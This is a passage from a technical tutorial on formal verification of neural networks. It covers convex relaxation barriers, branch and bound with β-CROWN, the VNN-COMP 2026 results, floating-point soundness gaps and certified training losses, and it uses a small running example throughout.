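| Any | not all | open | open | all |

The DeepPoly column uses a fixed lower slope, always 0 or always 1. A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several ReLUs jointly, such as by limiting h1 + h2.

The linear methods give a tighter upper bound on |x| than IBP does. The function equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 1] IBP adds the two terms' upper limits of 1 and returns 2. The linear methods bound the terms from above by the lines ½(x + 1) and ½(1 − x), which add up to 1, the true maximum. According to an earlier result that Baader and colleagues cite, no ReLU network for |x| makes IBP exact on every box.

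With two variables, even the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for some very simple functions. One example is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) on [0, 1]². The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so its upper line is ½(x − y) + ½, and adding y gives an upper bound of ½x + ½y + ½ on the whole function. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, while the function's true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max avoids this. Their argument has three steps:

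1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x = y there is a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps one state or switches exactly on that line.
2. In that neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle's bounds.
3. After shifting and rescaling, the only such network for max is y + ReLU(x − y), for which the triangle's upper limit is too high.

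This is surprising because max never decreases when either variable increases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range. The theorem rules out exact bounds, but inexact bounds can still be useful. For example, the upper bound of 1.5 is enough to prove that max(x, y) stays below 2.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs or its neighbours

The name "single-neuron barrier" is slightly misleading, because a relaxation of one neuron can get past it by using more than the neuron's interval. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by relaxing each ReLU over all the inputs that feed it. In the running example, two inequalities of this kind are enough:

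ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

These inequalities hold because x1 is at most 1 and x2 lies between −1 and 1. Adding the inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum and proves the query. In that work's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm built on such inequalities did better than the best possible algorithm limited to the triangle.

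Multi-neuron relaxations can reach the same result by constraining h1 + h2 directly, but this depends on which neurons they group. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) points out that an early method, k-ReLU, groups only unstable neurons. The network for max has one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 1.5. If the group also includes the stable neuron that passes on y, the relaxation yields the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y and returns exactly 1.

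The number of possible groups of neurons and constraints grows quickly, and so does the computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute joint constraints for only a small set of neurons and use single-neuron bounds elsewhere. They choose the set with the heuristics verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split on, since these target neurons whose single-neuron relaxation is too loose. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on digit classifiers and took 17% less time.

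### Why relaxing whole layers is still incomplete

Joint relaxation can extend from two neurons to an entire layer. This makes every bound exact for networks with one hidden layer, like the running example. The margin in such a network is a linear function of that layer, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. With a second hidden layer, relaxing each layer jointly is no longer enough to make every bound exact.

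Mao, Zhang and Vechev studied the strongest possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using four more ReLUs.

The reachable pairs (u1, u2) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, f = 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1 because u1 + u2 is at most 1. On each spike, one of the values is 0, and that value alone contributes 1 to f. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

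The convex hull must also contain every point between (2, 0) and (0, 2), including their midpoint (1, 1), where f is 0. No input produces (1, 1), but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude it later. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that constraints from later layers never remove a point that the earlier constraints allow. The best layerwise lower bound is therefore at most 0, so a verifier of this kind cannot prove that f stays above 0.5, however many neurons it handles in each layer.

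The same argument applies to any network that splits into a first part f1 and a second part f2. On an input region X, the layerwise lower bound is never higher than the minimum of f2 over the convex hull of f1(X). If f2 is lowest at a point that is in the hull but not in f1(X), the bound is below the network's true minimum on X.

The error can be arbitrarily large. For any input polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) that contains more than one point, and any number T, some network has a true minimum at least T above the layerwise limit. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant is enough to show this, but it also multiplies the true margin. A separate construction makes the error arbitrarily large relative to the network's true output range, using a function that is almost constant on the reachable set but varies widely elsewhere in the hull.

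Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. Suppose a method can relax up to 90% of a network's layers together. Inserting enough identity layers between f1 and f2 leaves the function unchanged, but no group the method can relax together then includes parts of both. The argument works for every fixed fraction below 100% and extends to sigmoid and tanh. The result is called a universal convex barrier, and its computer-checked proofs are in Lean.

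Some convex formulations are exact, so convexity alone does not cause the barrier. The convex hull of the whole network gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. *(DNN)^2* (2026) describes another existing exact formulation of ReLU verification, as a completely positive program. This is a convex problem over a particular set of matrices, and no efficient general method is known for solving it. Semidefinite relaxations are a more tractable compromise. They can capture interactions within a layer that the triangle misses, but Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is sometimes tighter.

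### Two ways to make the bounds exact again

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also give two positive results for the strongest layerwise relaxation. One rewrites the network. If its output y has true minimum m and true maximum n, they append

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

This leaves every output the network can produce unchanged and clips any other value to [m, n]. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. This is a linear constraint on a single layer, so every point in the layer's convex hull also satisfies it, and the bounds become exactly m and n.

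However, the construction needs m and n, the values the verifier was trying to find. Guessing m too high would change the function, and checking the guess would mean solving the original problem. The result is useful for understanding what networks can express, since it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function on a given polytope has some ReLU network that this relaxation bounds exactly, whereas the triangle relaxation has no such network even for max.

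The other route is to divide the input region into convex pieces. If each piece remains a convex polytope after every layer, the convex hulls add no extra points and the bounds are exact. In the example with f, three pieces are enough to make the lower limit exact. The pair (u1, u2) covers the triangle where both hidden units are active and a segment of an axis where one of them is inactive. None of these hulls contains the midpoint (1, 1), and the lower limit on each piece is 1.

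This method needs no advance knowledge of the answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and finding them can take a lot of computation. The paper gives no practical algorithm for it, but shows that stronger relaxations can need far fewer pieces. For the paper's network that computes the maximum of d numbers, the joint relaxation is exact without any splitting. Splitting one ReLU at a time until single-neuron bounds are certain to be exact takes 2^(d−1) pieces, or 512 for ten numbers. A robustness query may need fewer, since it can stop as soon as the lower limit is positive. Practical verifiers use this kind of splitting in branch and bound.

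### How looseness grows

If x1 and x2 in the running example vary by ε instead of 1, the lower limits on the margin are:

| Method | Lower limit | Proves robustness up to |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | ε = 1.25 |
| CROWN or triangle | 2.5 − 3ε | ε ≈ 0.83 |
| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | ε = 0.625 |

All three methods agree when ε is close to 0, and their errors grow in proportion to ε. In larger networks the errors usually grow faster than this, because a larger ε also makes more ReLUs unstable. Suppose a unit's input lies in an interval with centre c and radius r. If r is at most |c|, the unit is stable and adds no error. If r is larger, the largest gap between the unit's upper line and the ReLU is (r² − c²)/(2r). For a centre of 1, the gap is 0 at radius 1, 0.75 at radius 2 and about 1.9 at radius 4. Chiu and colleagues cite the growing number of unstable neurons as a main reason verifiers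 based on linear relaxations become less effective at larger perturbation radii.

Depth adds to the problem because loose bounds in one layer carry over into the next. IBP accumulates error even in layers without ReLUs. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses random rotations of n values, which leave distances unchanged. Each layer multiplies the IBP radius by about √(2n/π), which is roughly 8 for 100 neurons. After five layers, the IBP interval is about 4,000 times wider than the true range, while CROWN would be exact because every layer is linear.

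Mao, Müller and colleagues found that IBP's tightness in a randomly initialized network falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width, but that training with IBP raises it considerably. This partly explains why such loose bounds can be useful in training.

### Telling a loose bound from a real weakness

When the lower bound on the margin is negative, the quickest check is to run the network at the input where the linear lower function is smallest. In the running example that function is 0.5 − x1, which is smallest at x1 = 1. The true margin at (1, 0, 0) is 0.5, so this input is not a counterexample, but it shows that the true minimum is between −0.5 and 0.5. If no ReLU had been unstable, CROWN's bound would have been exact, and the same check would have found a counterexample.

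A stronger attack may lower the upper end of that range, and a tighter relaxation may raise the lower end. If the lower end rises a lot, as it does here from −1.5 to −0.5 and then 0.5, much of the original shortfall came from loose bounds. If an attack finds a margin at or below zero, the property is false, and tighter bounds will not prove it.

Chiu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on many inputs, for perturbations limited in Euclidean distance. On one handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks, α-CROWN certified none of the inputs, but PGD failed to break 98.5% of them. The team's tighter bounds certified 90.5%, and 96.5% with branch and bound, so almost all of α-CROWN's failures came from loose bounds. On another digit network, α-CROWN certified 1.5% of inputs, PGD failed to break 50.5%, and the best verifier certified 49.5%. About half of those inputs were therefore vulnerable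 or misclassified, and α-CROWN failed on most of the rest because its bounds were loose.

Even a complete verifier leaves some inputs undecided when it runs out of time. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues at ε = 0.05, the exact solver left about 41% of the test inputs undecided after an hour on each. More time or a faster computer could settle those inputs, but it would not change the results of the triangle relaxation's linear programs, which had already finished.

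It therefore helps to record whether an "unknown" came from a finished calculation or a timeout. α-CROWN can fail in either way. If its lower bound is still rising when time runs out, more tuning steps may complete the proof. If the bound has levelled off below zero, as in the running example, the verifier needs to use a tighter relaxation or split the problem into smaller cases.

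## Certifying a network and settling the undecided cases

To certify a network, practical tools try cheap methods on each test input first and keep the expensive ones for the queries that remain:

1. Run the network on the input itself. If the label is wrong, the input cannot count as certified.
2. Search for a counterexample with an attack such as PGD.
3. Compute bounds with IBP or CROWN, and stop if the lower limit on the margin is positive.
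4. Tighten the bounds, usually by tuning the slopes with α-CROWN.
5. Split the query into smaller cases and bound each one. Split the undecided cases again, until the verifier has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The attack comes early because no bound can prove a false property, so tightening bounds on one wastes time. Step 5 is called branch and bound.

Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 verification competition VNN-COMP, runs only the quick steps, PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. But it proved only 544 properties, against the winner's 1,982. A simple attack was therefore enough to find most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than tuned bounds. The comparison slightly understates what the quick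 bounds can prove, because the designers of three image benchmarks had removed instances that CROWN could easily prove.

### Splitting on a ReLU

A ReLU split divides a query according to the sign of one unstable unit's input. In each case the unit has a fixed state and is linear, so it needs no relaxation. With x1 and x2 free and x3 = 0, the running example has two unstable units, with inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. CROWN gives these lower limits on the margin:

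| Case | Linear lower function | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − ½x1 + ½x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − ½x2 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 settles the half of the box where the sum is negative, but the other half still has a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting that half on the sign of x1 − x2 settles it. The three resulting cases cover the whole box, and each has a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the property that α-CROWN could not.

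Two units have four combinations of states, but the proof needed only three cases. The reduction can be much larger in a bigger network. If a query has 20 unstable units and the verifier settles a case after five splits, it can skip all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of the other 15 units' states in that case.

Branch and bound can also find counterexamples. If x3 varies too, the margin in the last case is exactly 2.5 − 2·x1 − x3. Its lowest value is −0.5, at x1 = x3 = 1. This leads to the counterexample (1, 0, 1), which PGD missed when it started at the origin.

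### How β-CROWN uses the split constraints

After a split, CROWN replaces the unit with its exact linear form, but it still minimizes the final function over the whole box, including inputs that belong to other cases. This did no harm above because every minimum happened to lie in the right case, but it matters if x1 can go up to 2. In the case with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is exactly 2.5 − x1 + x2. Its minimum over the box is −0.5, at (2, −1), which is outside the case because x1 + x2 is 1 there. No unstable units remain to split, so CROWN alone cannot decide the case.

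β-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the split constraint to the function, with a multiplier β that is never negative:

- in a case with z ≤ 0, it adds βz
- in a case with z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz

Either term is at most 0 throughout the case, so the function is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 for the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the example's function becomes 2.5 − x1 + x2 + (x1 + x2) = 2.5 + 2·x2. Its minimum over the box is 0.5, which is the true minimum of the case. (The query as a whole is false for this larger box, since the margin at (2, 0) is −1.5.)

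A good β can also make a split unnecessary. With only the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, CROWN's lower function is 1.3 − 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2, whose minimum is again −0.5. Setting β to 0.6 raises this lower bound to 0.1, so the verifier can prove this half without splitting on x1 − x2.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β by gradient together with the slopes α. This takes little extra computation, because each split adds one number that changes one coefficient when the backward pass reaches that unit. Once every unit has a fixed state, the best β gives the exact minimum over the case. If a case contains no inputs, increasing β pushes the bound above zero, which correctly rules the case out. This makes ReLU splitting with β-CROWN complete, apart from rounding and time limits.

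### Splitting the input box

A verifier can instead split the range of a feature. Smaller boxes give narrower intervals at each ReLU, so the relaxation is tighter. Splitting x1 at 0 in the running example gives lower limits of about 1.17 for the negative half and −0.17 for the positive half. Splitting the positive half at 0.5 gives limits of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes are enough for a proof. If the verifier splits x2 first, both halves have a limit of −0.17, and the proof needs at least four boxes. Tools use heuristics to choose which feature or unit to split, and a poor choice can multiply the work.

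Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers, and it works for any activation function because a smooth curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to verify stability and safety conditions for control systems, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Input splitting works poorly for images, where thousands of pixels each have a small effect and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

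### Cutting planes and mixed-integer solvers

A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is a cut. It excludes the point with h1 = h2 = 1.5 that held CROWN's limit down at −0.5. GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to bound propagation in the same way as β-CROWN adds splits, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0:

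margin ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ(h1 + h2 − 2)

With γ = 1 this is exactly 0.5, and no split is needed. Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network. A mixed-integer solver can generate them, and BICCOS, another part of α,β-CROWN, infers them from branches it has already settled. For example, if the verifier has proved the case where unit 1 is active and unit 2 is inactive, it can exclude that combination from the rest of the search.

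Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable ReLU exactly, using its 0-or-1 state variable s and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s is 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and if s is 1, they force h to equal z. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, they reduce to the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts from the same loose bounds and then runs branch and bound on the state variables. Tight limits l and u improve the starting bounds, so α,β-CROWN first computes these limits with α-CROWN. α,β-CROWN uses this combination only for smaller networks, since general-purpose solvers do not scale to large ones.

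### Counting certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Undecided inputs count as not certified, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. Adding the undecided share gives an upper bound.

Results that Kaulen contributed to the competition show how much this matters. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each of two networks with the same seven-layer design, one wider than the other. He used ε = 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table divides the images into four groups, with the counterexample share calculated from the other figures.

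| Network | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% | 16.46% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% | 14.63% |

The wide network could be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. Leaving the undecided images out of the denominator would be misleading, because it would raise both certified accuracies to about 70% and hide that the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images.

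A useful report gives the undecided share next to the certified accuracy and states ε, the verifier, its time limit and the hardware. Without the time limit, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in results between two networks comes from the networks or from how long the verifier ran.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in its regular track, and six more benchmarks with 245 instances in an extended track. The networks ranged from tiny controllers to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Besides image robustness, the tools had to verify properties of aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, malware detection and sentence classification. The organizers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and gave no bonus for speed. They scaled each benchmark's points so that the best tool received 100, which kept the sentence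 classification benchmark, with almost a third of all instances, from dominating the total.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

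α,β-CROWN also won the extended track. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, slope tuning, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a GPU.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances. Of the 209 it did not solve, 77 were on vision transformers, 63 on residual networks for two image datasets, and 28 on fully connected image classifiers with short time limits. Another 22 came from a benchmark of 60 queries on networks trained for certification, which Kaulen chose to include many that α,β-CROWN found slow or could not finish. These are mostly image classifiers with thousands of inputs, where even good bounds leave too many cases to split.

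A high score is limited evidence of soundness, because the competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and optimizes from the most promising ones, reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 of them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. That benchmark might not expose false proofs, because its designers had filtered out instances on which a strong attack succeeded. On a residual-network benchmark, ACT proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer results may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

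The count of incorrect results also mixes serious errors with harmless ones. It includes cases where a tool correctly reported that a counterexample exists but failed to supply a valid one. Agate's 955 penalties came at least partly from a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence benchmark, where it scored zero despite solving 89% of the instances. α,β-CROWN's single penalty was on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

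### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Computers round almost every result, so a bound that is valid in exact arithmetic may be slightly too high or too low when computed. The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up to the nearest available number after each operation, so the interval always contains the exact result. Not every tool does this. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to find concrete inputs on which two verifiers were unsound.

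Outward rounding keeps bounds valid for the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and its results depend on the precision and the order of additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier's correct conclusion about the ideal network can be false for the deployed one. In one example, a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In double precision, this order gives the correct result, 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost in rounding because the next representable number is 2⁵³ + 2, and the final sum is 0. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, applied in the original order, returns exactly 512 and so excludes the 0 that the deployed network may compute.

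They built neurons like this into a handwritten-digit classifier so that an unexpected sum would change the predictions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate on one image at a time and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

The team then tested ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the backdoor in the batch-dependent network, but none detected the one triggered by a change of precision or the one with the 512 ones. The precision result is more worrying in practice because people often run networks at a different precision from the one used for verification. The backdoor with the 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried.

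These networks were malicious by design. In an ordinary network, a lower limit well above zero is a good practical safeguard, though not a proof. For a stronger guarantee, Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployment deterministic and having the verifier use the same precision, rounding and order of additions. A cruder option, which works for any order, is to widen the interval for each sum by a bound from standard error analysis. The computed sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation. For the 512 ones this is about 1,026, so an interval widened by that amount contains the 0. Widening every sum this way loosens the bounds, especially in large layers.

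Another approach is to verify the network's program code, modelling its floating-point operations exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones. Exact modelling is therefore possible, but these tools cannot yet replace bound propagation.

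Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organizers did not penalize a competing proof on the basis of that result.

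### Bugs and mismatched specifications

Looking for bugs in a verifier by sampling takes little computation. The test runs the network on random inputs from the box and checks that every value in every layer lies within the computed bounds. A single value outside them proves that something is wrong. ACT includes such a check but still had ten penalties in the competition. Samples can miss errors that affect only a small part of the box.

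A proof can also be correct but cover a different property from the one intended. Suppose a program divides each feature by 0.5 before passing it to the network. A proof that the network tolerates changes of 1 to its inputs then covers changes of only 0.5 in the original data. George and colleagues list similar mismatches in padding and attention masks. The verifier may work correctly in such cases, so better bounds would not reveal the mistake.

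Language makes this harder because a box of numbers poorly describes the set of sentences that share a meaning. In the competition's sentence benchmark, each box is the smallest one that contains the vectors for a set of generated variations of one sentence. A proof covers every vector in the box, including many that match no sentence, but it doesn't cover paraphrases whose vectors lie outside.

VNN-LIB, the file format for specifications, was a source of error. Version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

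### Checking a certificate independently

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is a large program with GPU code and many heuristics. A user can have it produce a certificate and check that with a much smaller program, instead of proving the whole verifier correct. For the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 in the running example, a certificate could contain the state of the first unit, the limits −2 and 2 for the second, its upper line ½z + 1 and the final function 1.5 − ½x1 + ½x2. The checker repeats the arithmetic and confirms that the minimum is 0.5. It does not have to reproduce how the verifier chose the split or tuned the slopes. To accept the whole proof, it would also have to check the other two cases and confirm that the three cover the box.

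TorchLean, the Lean framework by George and colleagues, uses this approach. Its certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN contain the interval for each ReLU's input, the linear bounds at each step, the slopes α and, optionally, the fixed states of units. The checker recomputes each step from the network's definition in Lean and rejects the certificate if the numbers do not match. The aim is to prove that if the checker accepts a certificate for network G and property P, then P holds for G. With that theorem, a mistake in the outside tool can cause a rejection but not a false proof.

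The checked results are still modest. On 30 robustness queries for handwritten-digit networks, TorchLean's own IBP proved none and its CROWN proved six, with or without tuned slopes. An outside α-CROWN program proved 13, but the Lean checker had not verified those proofs. In another test, a linear classifier for 8 × 8 digit images classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 at ε = 0.02, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per check. This task is much easier because a linear classifier has no ReLUs to relax. George and colleagues are still working on branch and bound inside Lean.

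The strength of a checked result depends on the arithmetic the checker used. Lean's core can check proofs about real numbers and about TorchLean's own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, for which the team proved that interval operations with outward rounding are sound. It cannot check proofs about the processor's built-in floating-point numbers, which the checker used for the 30 digit queries, so the six proofs there still depend on the processor's arithmetic behaving as expected.

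The exact model is currently too slow to use everywhere. In a test on a neural controller, one stage of training took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model. TorchLean explicitly assumes that its GPU code agrees with the formal definition.

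## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

Branch and bound can finish a proof when the first bounds are slightly too loose, but it makes little progress when they are very loose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports an example on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A seven-layer network trained against attacks withstood AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, on 73.3% of the test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust. The verifier proved 64.4% robust for a network with the same architecture that was produced by certified training, which computes the loss from propagated bounds.

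### Three versions of the loss

For two classes, the usual training loss is the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

The loss is close to 0 when the margin is large and positive, and it grows almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative. Training uses the correct label's margin, so a misclassified example has a negative margin. With more than two classes, the loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the correct label's margin over class i.

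Robust training should lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the box. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training methods use estimates:

loss at an attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the lower limits on the margins

Adversarial training minimizes the left-hand side, using an input found by an attack such as PGD. Certified training in its original form minimizes the right-hand side. The second inequality holds because the loss rises as any margin falls.

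In the running example with x1 and x2 free and correct label A, the values are:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| CROWN's lower limit | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP's lower limit | −1.5 | 1.70 |

An attack that reaches x1 = 1 finds the true worst case. One that gets stuck at the origin returns a loss of only 0.08, which leaves adversarial training almost nothing to reduce. Training on the upper estimates instead penalizes the network for margins that no input produces. But if an upper estimate falls below log 2 (about 0.69), every lower limit is positive and the example is proved robust.

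### What the bounds do to the weights

Suppose training can change only the weight of x2 in the running example, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2). For w between 0 and 1, the lowest margin and its limits are:

- true minimum: 0.5
- CROWN: 0.5 − w
- IBP: 0.5 − 2w

Adversarial training does not change w, because the worst-case margin doesn't depend on it. The IBP loss has a slope of about 1.64 at w = 1, so one gradient step of size 0.5 lowers w to about 0.18. IBP's lower bound is then 0.14, which proves the query that α-CROWN could not prove for the original network.

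The true worst case is still 0.5, but the function has changed. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the margin has risen from 1.5 to about 2.3. The network's output now barely depends on x2, which would reduce accuracy if x2 helped to tell the classes apart. Singh and colleagues call this over-regularization, because the loss pushes the network towards simpler behaviour than robustness requires.

### The training schedule

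A deep network with ordinary random weights has such wide IBP intervals that the loss gives gradient descent no useful direction. Training therefore begins with narrow boxes and widens them. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma's schedule has 160 epochs (passes through the training data):

1. **Initialization.** The weights start from a normal distribution with low variance, which keeps the intervals from exploding with depth. Shi and colleagues proposed this method in 2021, and recent work generally uses it.
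2. **Warm-up.** The network trains for one epoch on the ordinary loss.
3. **Ramp-up.** Over 80 epochs, the training radius grows from 0 to its target.
4. **Full radius.** Training continues at the target radius, and the learning rate drops to a fifth of its value at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140.

At ε = 8/255 the schedule has 260 epochs, with the same ramp-up and later drops in the learning rate. Kaulen and colleagues describe a common form of ramp-up in which the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter and linearly after that. In the running example, IBP's lower limit at radius ε is 2.5 − 4ε, so the loss is 0.08 at radius 0, 0.20 at 0.25, 0.47 at 0.5 and 1.70 at 1. Most of the increase comes at the larger radii, which the ramp-up reaches after the network has had time to adapt.

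Training usually adds two penalties to the loss. One, also by Shi and colleagues, stabilizes the bounds during ramp-up. The other is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, the same values by which IBP multiplies each layer's radii.

Most of these networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of examples. This helps balance the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs. After training, the averages are fixed, so the verifier can treat the normalization as part of an affine layer.

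The training radius need not equal the test radius. Kaulen and colleagues found that using a larger training radius was an important way to raise certified accuracy in several settings. At ε = 2/255, De Palma also lets the attack search beyond the box, up to 2.1 times the radius.

### Losses built from bounds alone

IBP training, as Gowal and colleagues introduced it, combines the ordinary loss with the loss at IBP's lower limits:

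κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 during ramp-up. Some later work dropped the clean term, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it matters. Their best configurations often used higher values of κ and longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than earlier studies did.

CROWN-IBP training replaces IBP's lower limit with a mixture:

β · CROWN-IBP limit + (1 − β) · IBP limit

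The weight β usually falls from 1 to 0, so training starts with the tighter bound and finishes with the looser one. Both bounds are valid, so every mixture of them is valid too. In the running example, β = 0.5 gives a bound of −1 and a loss of 1.31.

### Losses that mix bounds with attacks

Newer methods give up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper estimate. This doesn't make the final verification unsound, because the verifier computes valid bounds for the finished network. Write m_adv for the margin at the attacked input and m_IBP for IBP's lower limit. Three widely used losses are:

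- SABR: loss(IBP's lower limit over a smaller box of radius τε)
- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · loss(m_adv) + α · loss(m_IBP)
- CC-IBP: loss((1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP)

SABR centres its smaller box on the attacked input, after moving that input inwards just enough for the box to fit inside the original one. The parameters τ and α lie between 0 and 1. (This α is a different quantity from the slopes in α-CROWN.)

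Suppose the attack finds the true worst case in the running example. At α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.47 and 1.70 to get 1.09. CC-IBP averages the margins 0.5 and −1.5 to get −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. Because the logistic loss is convex, MTL-IBP's loss is never lower than CC-IBP's at the same α. With τ = 0.5, SABR's box covers x1 from 0 to 1 and a range of length 1 for x2. IBP's lower limit on the margin over this box is also −0.5. SABR and CC-IBP agree in this small network whenever τ = α, but they generally differ in deeper networks.

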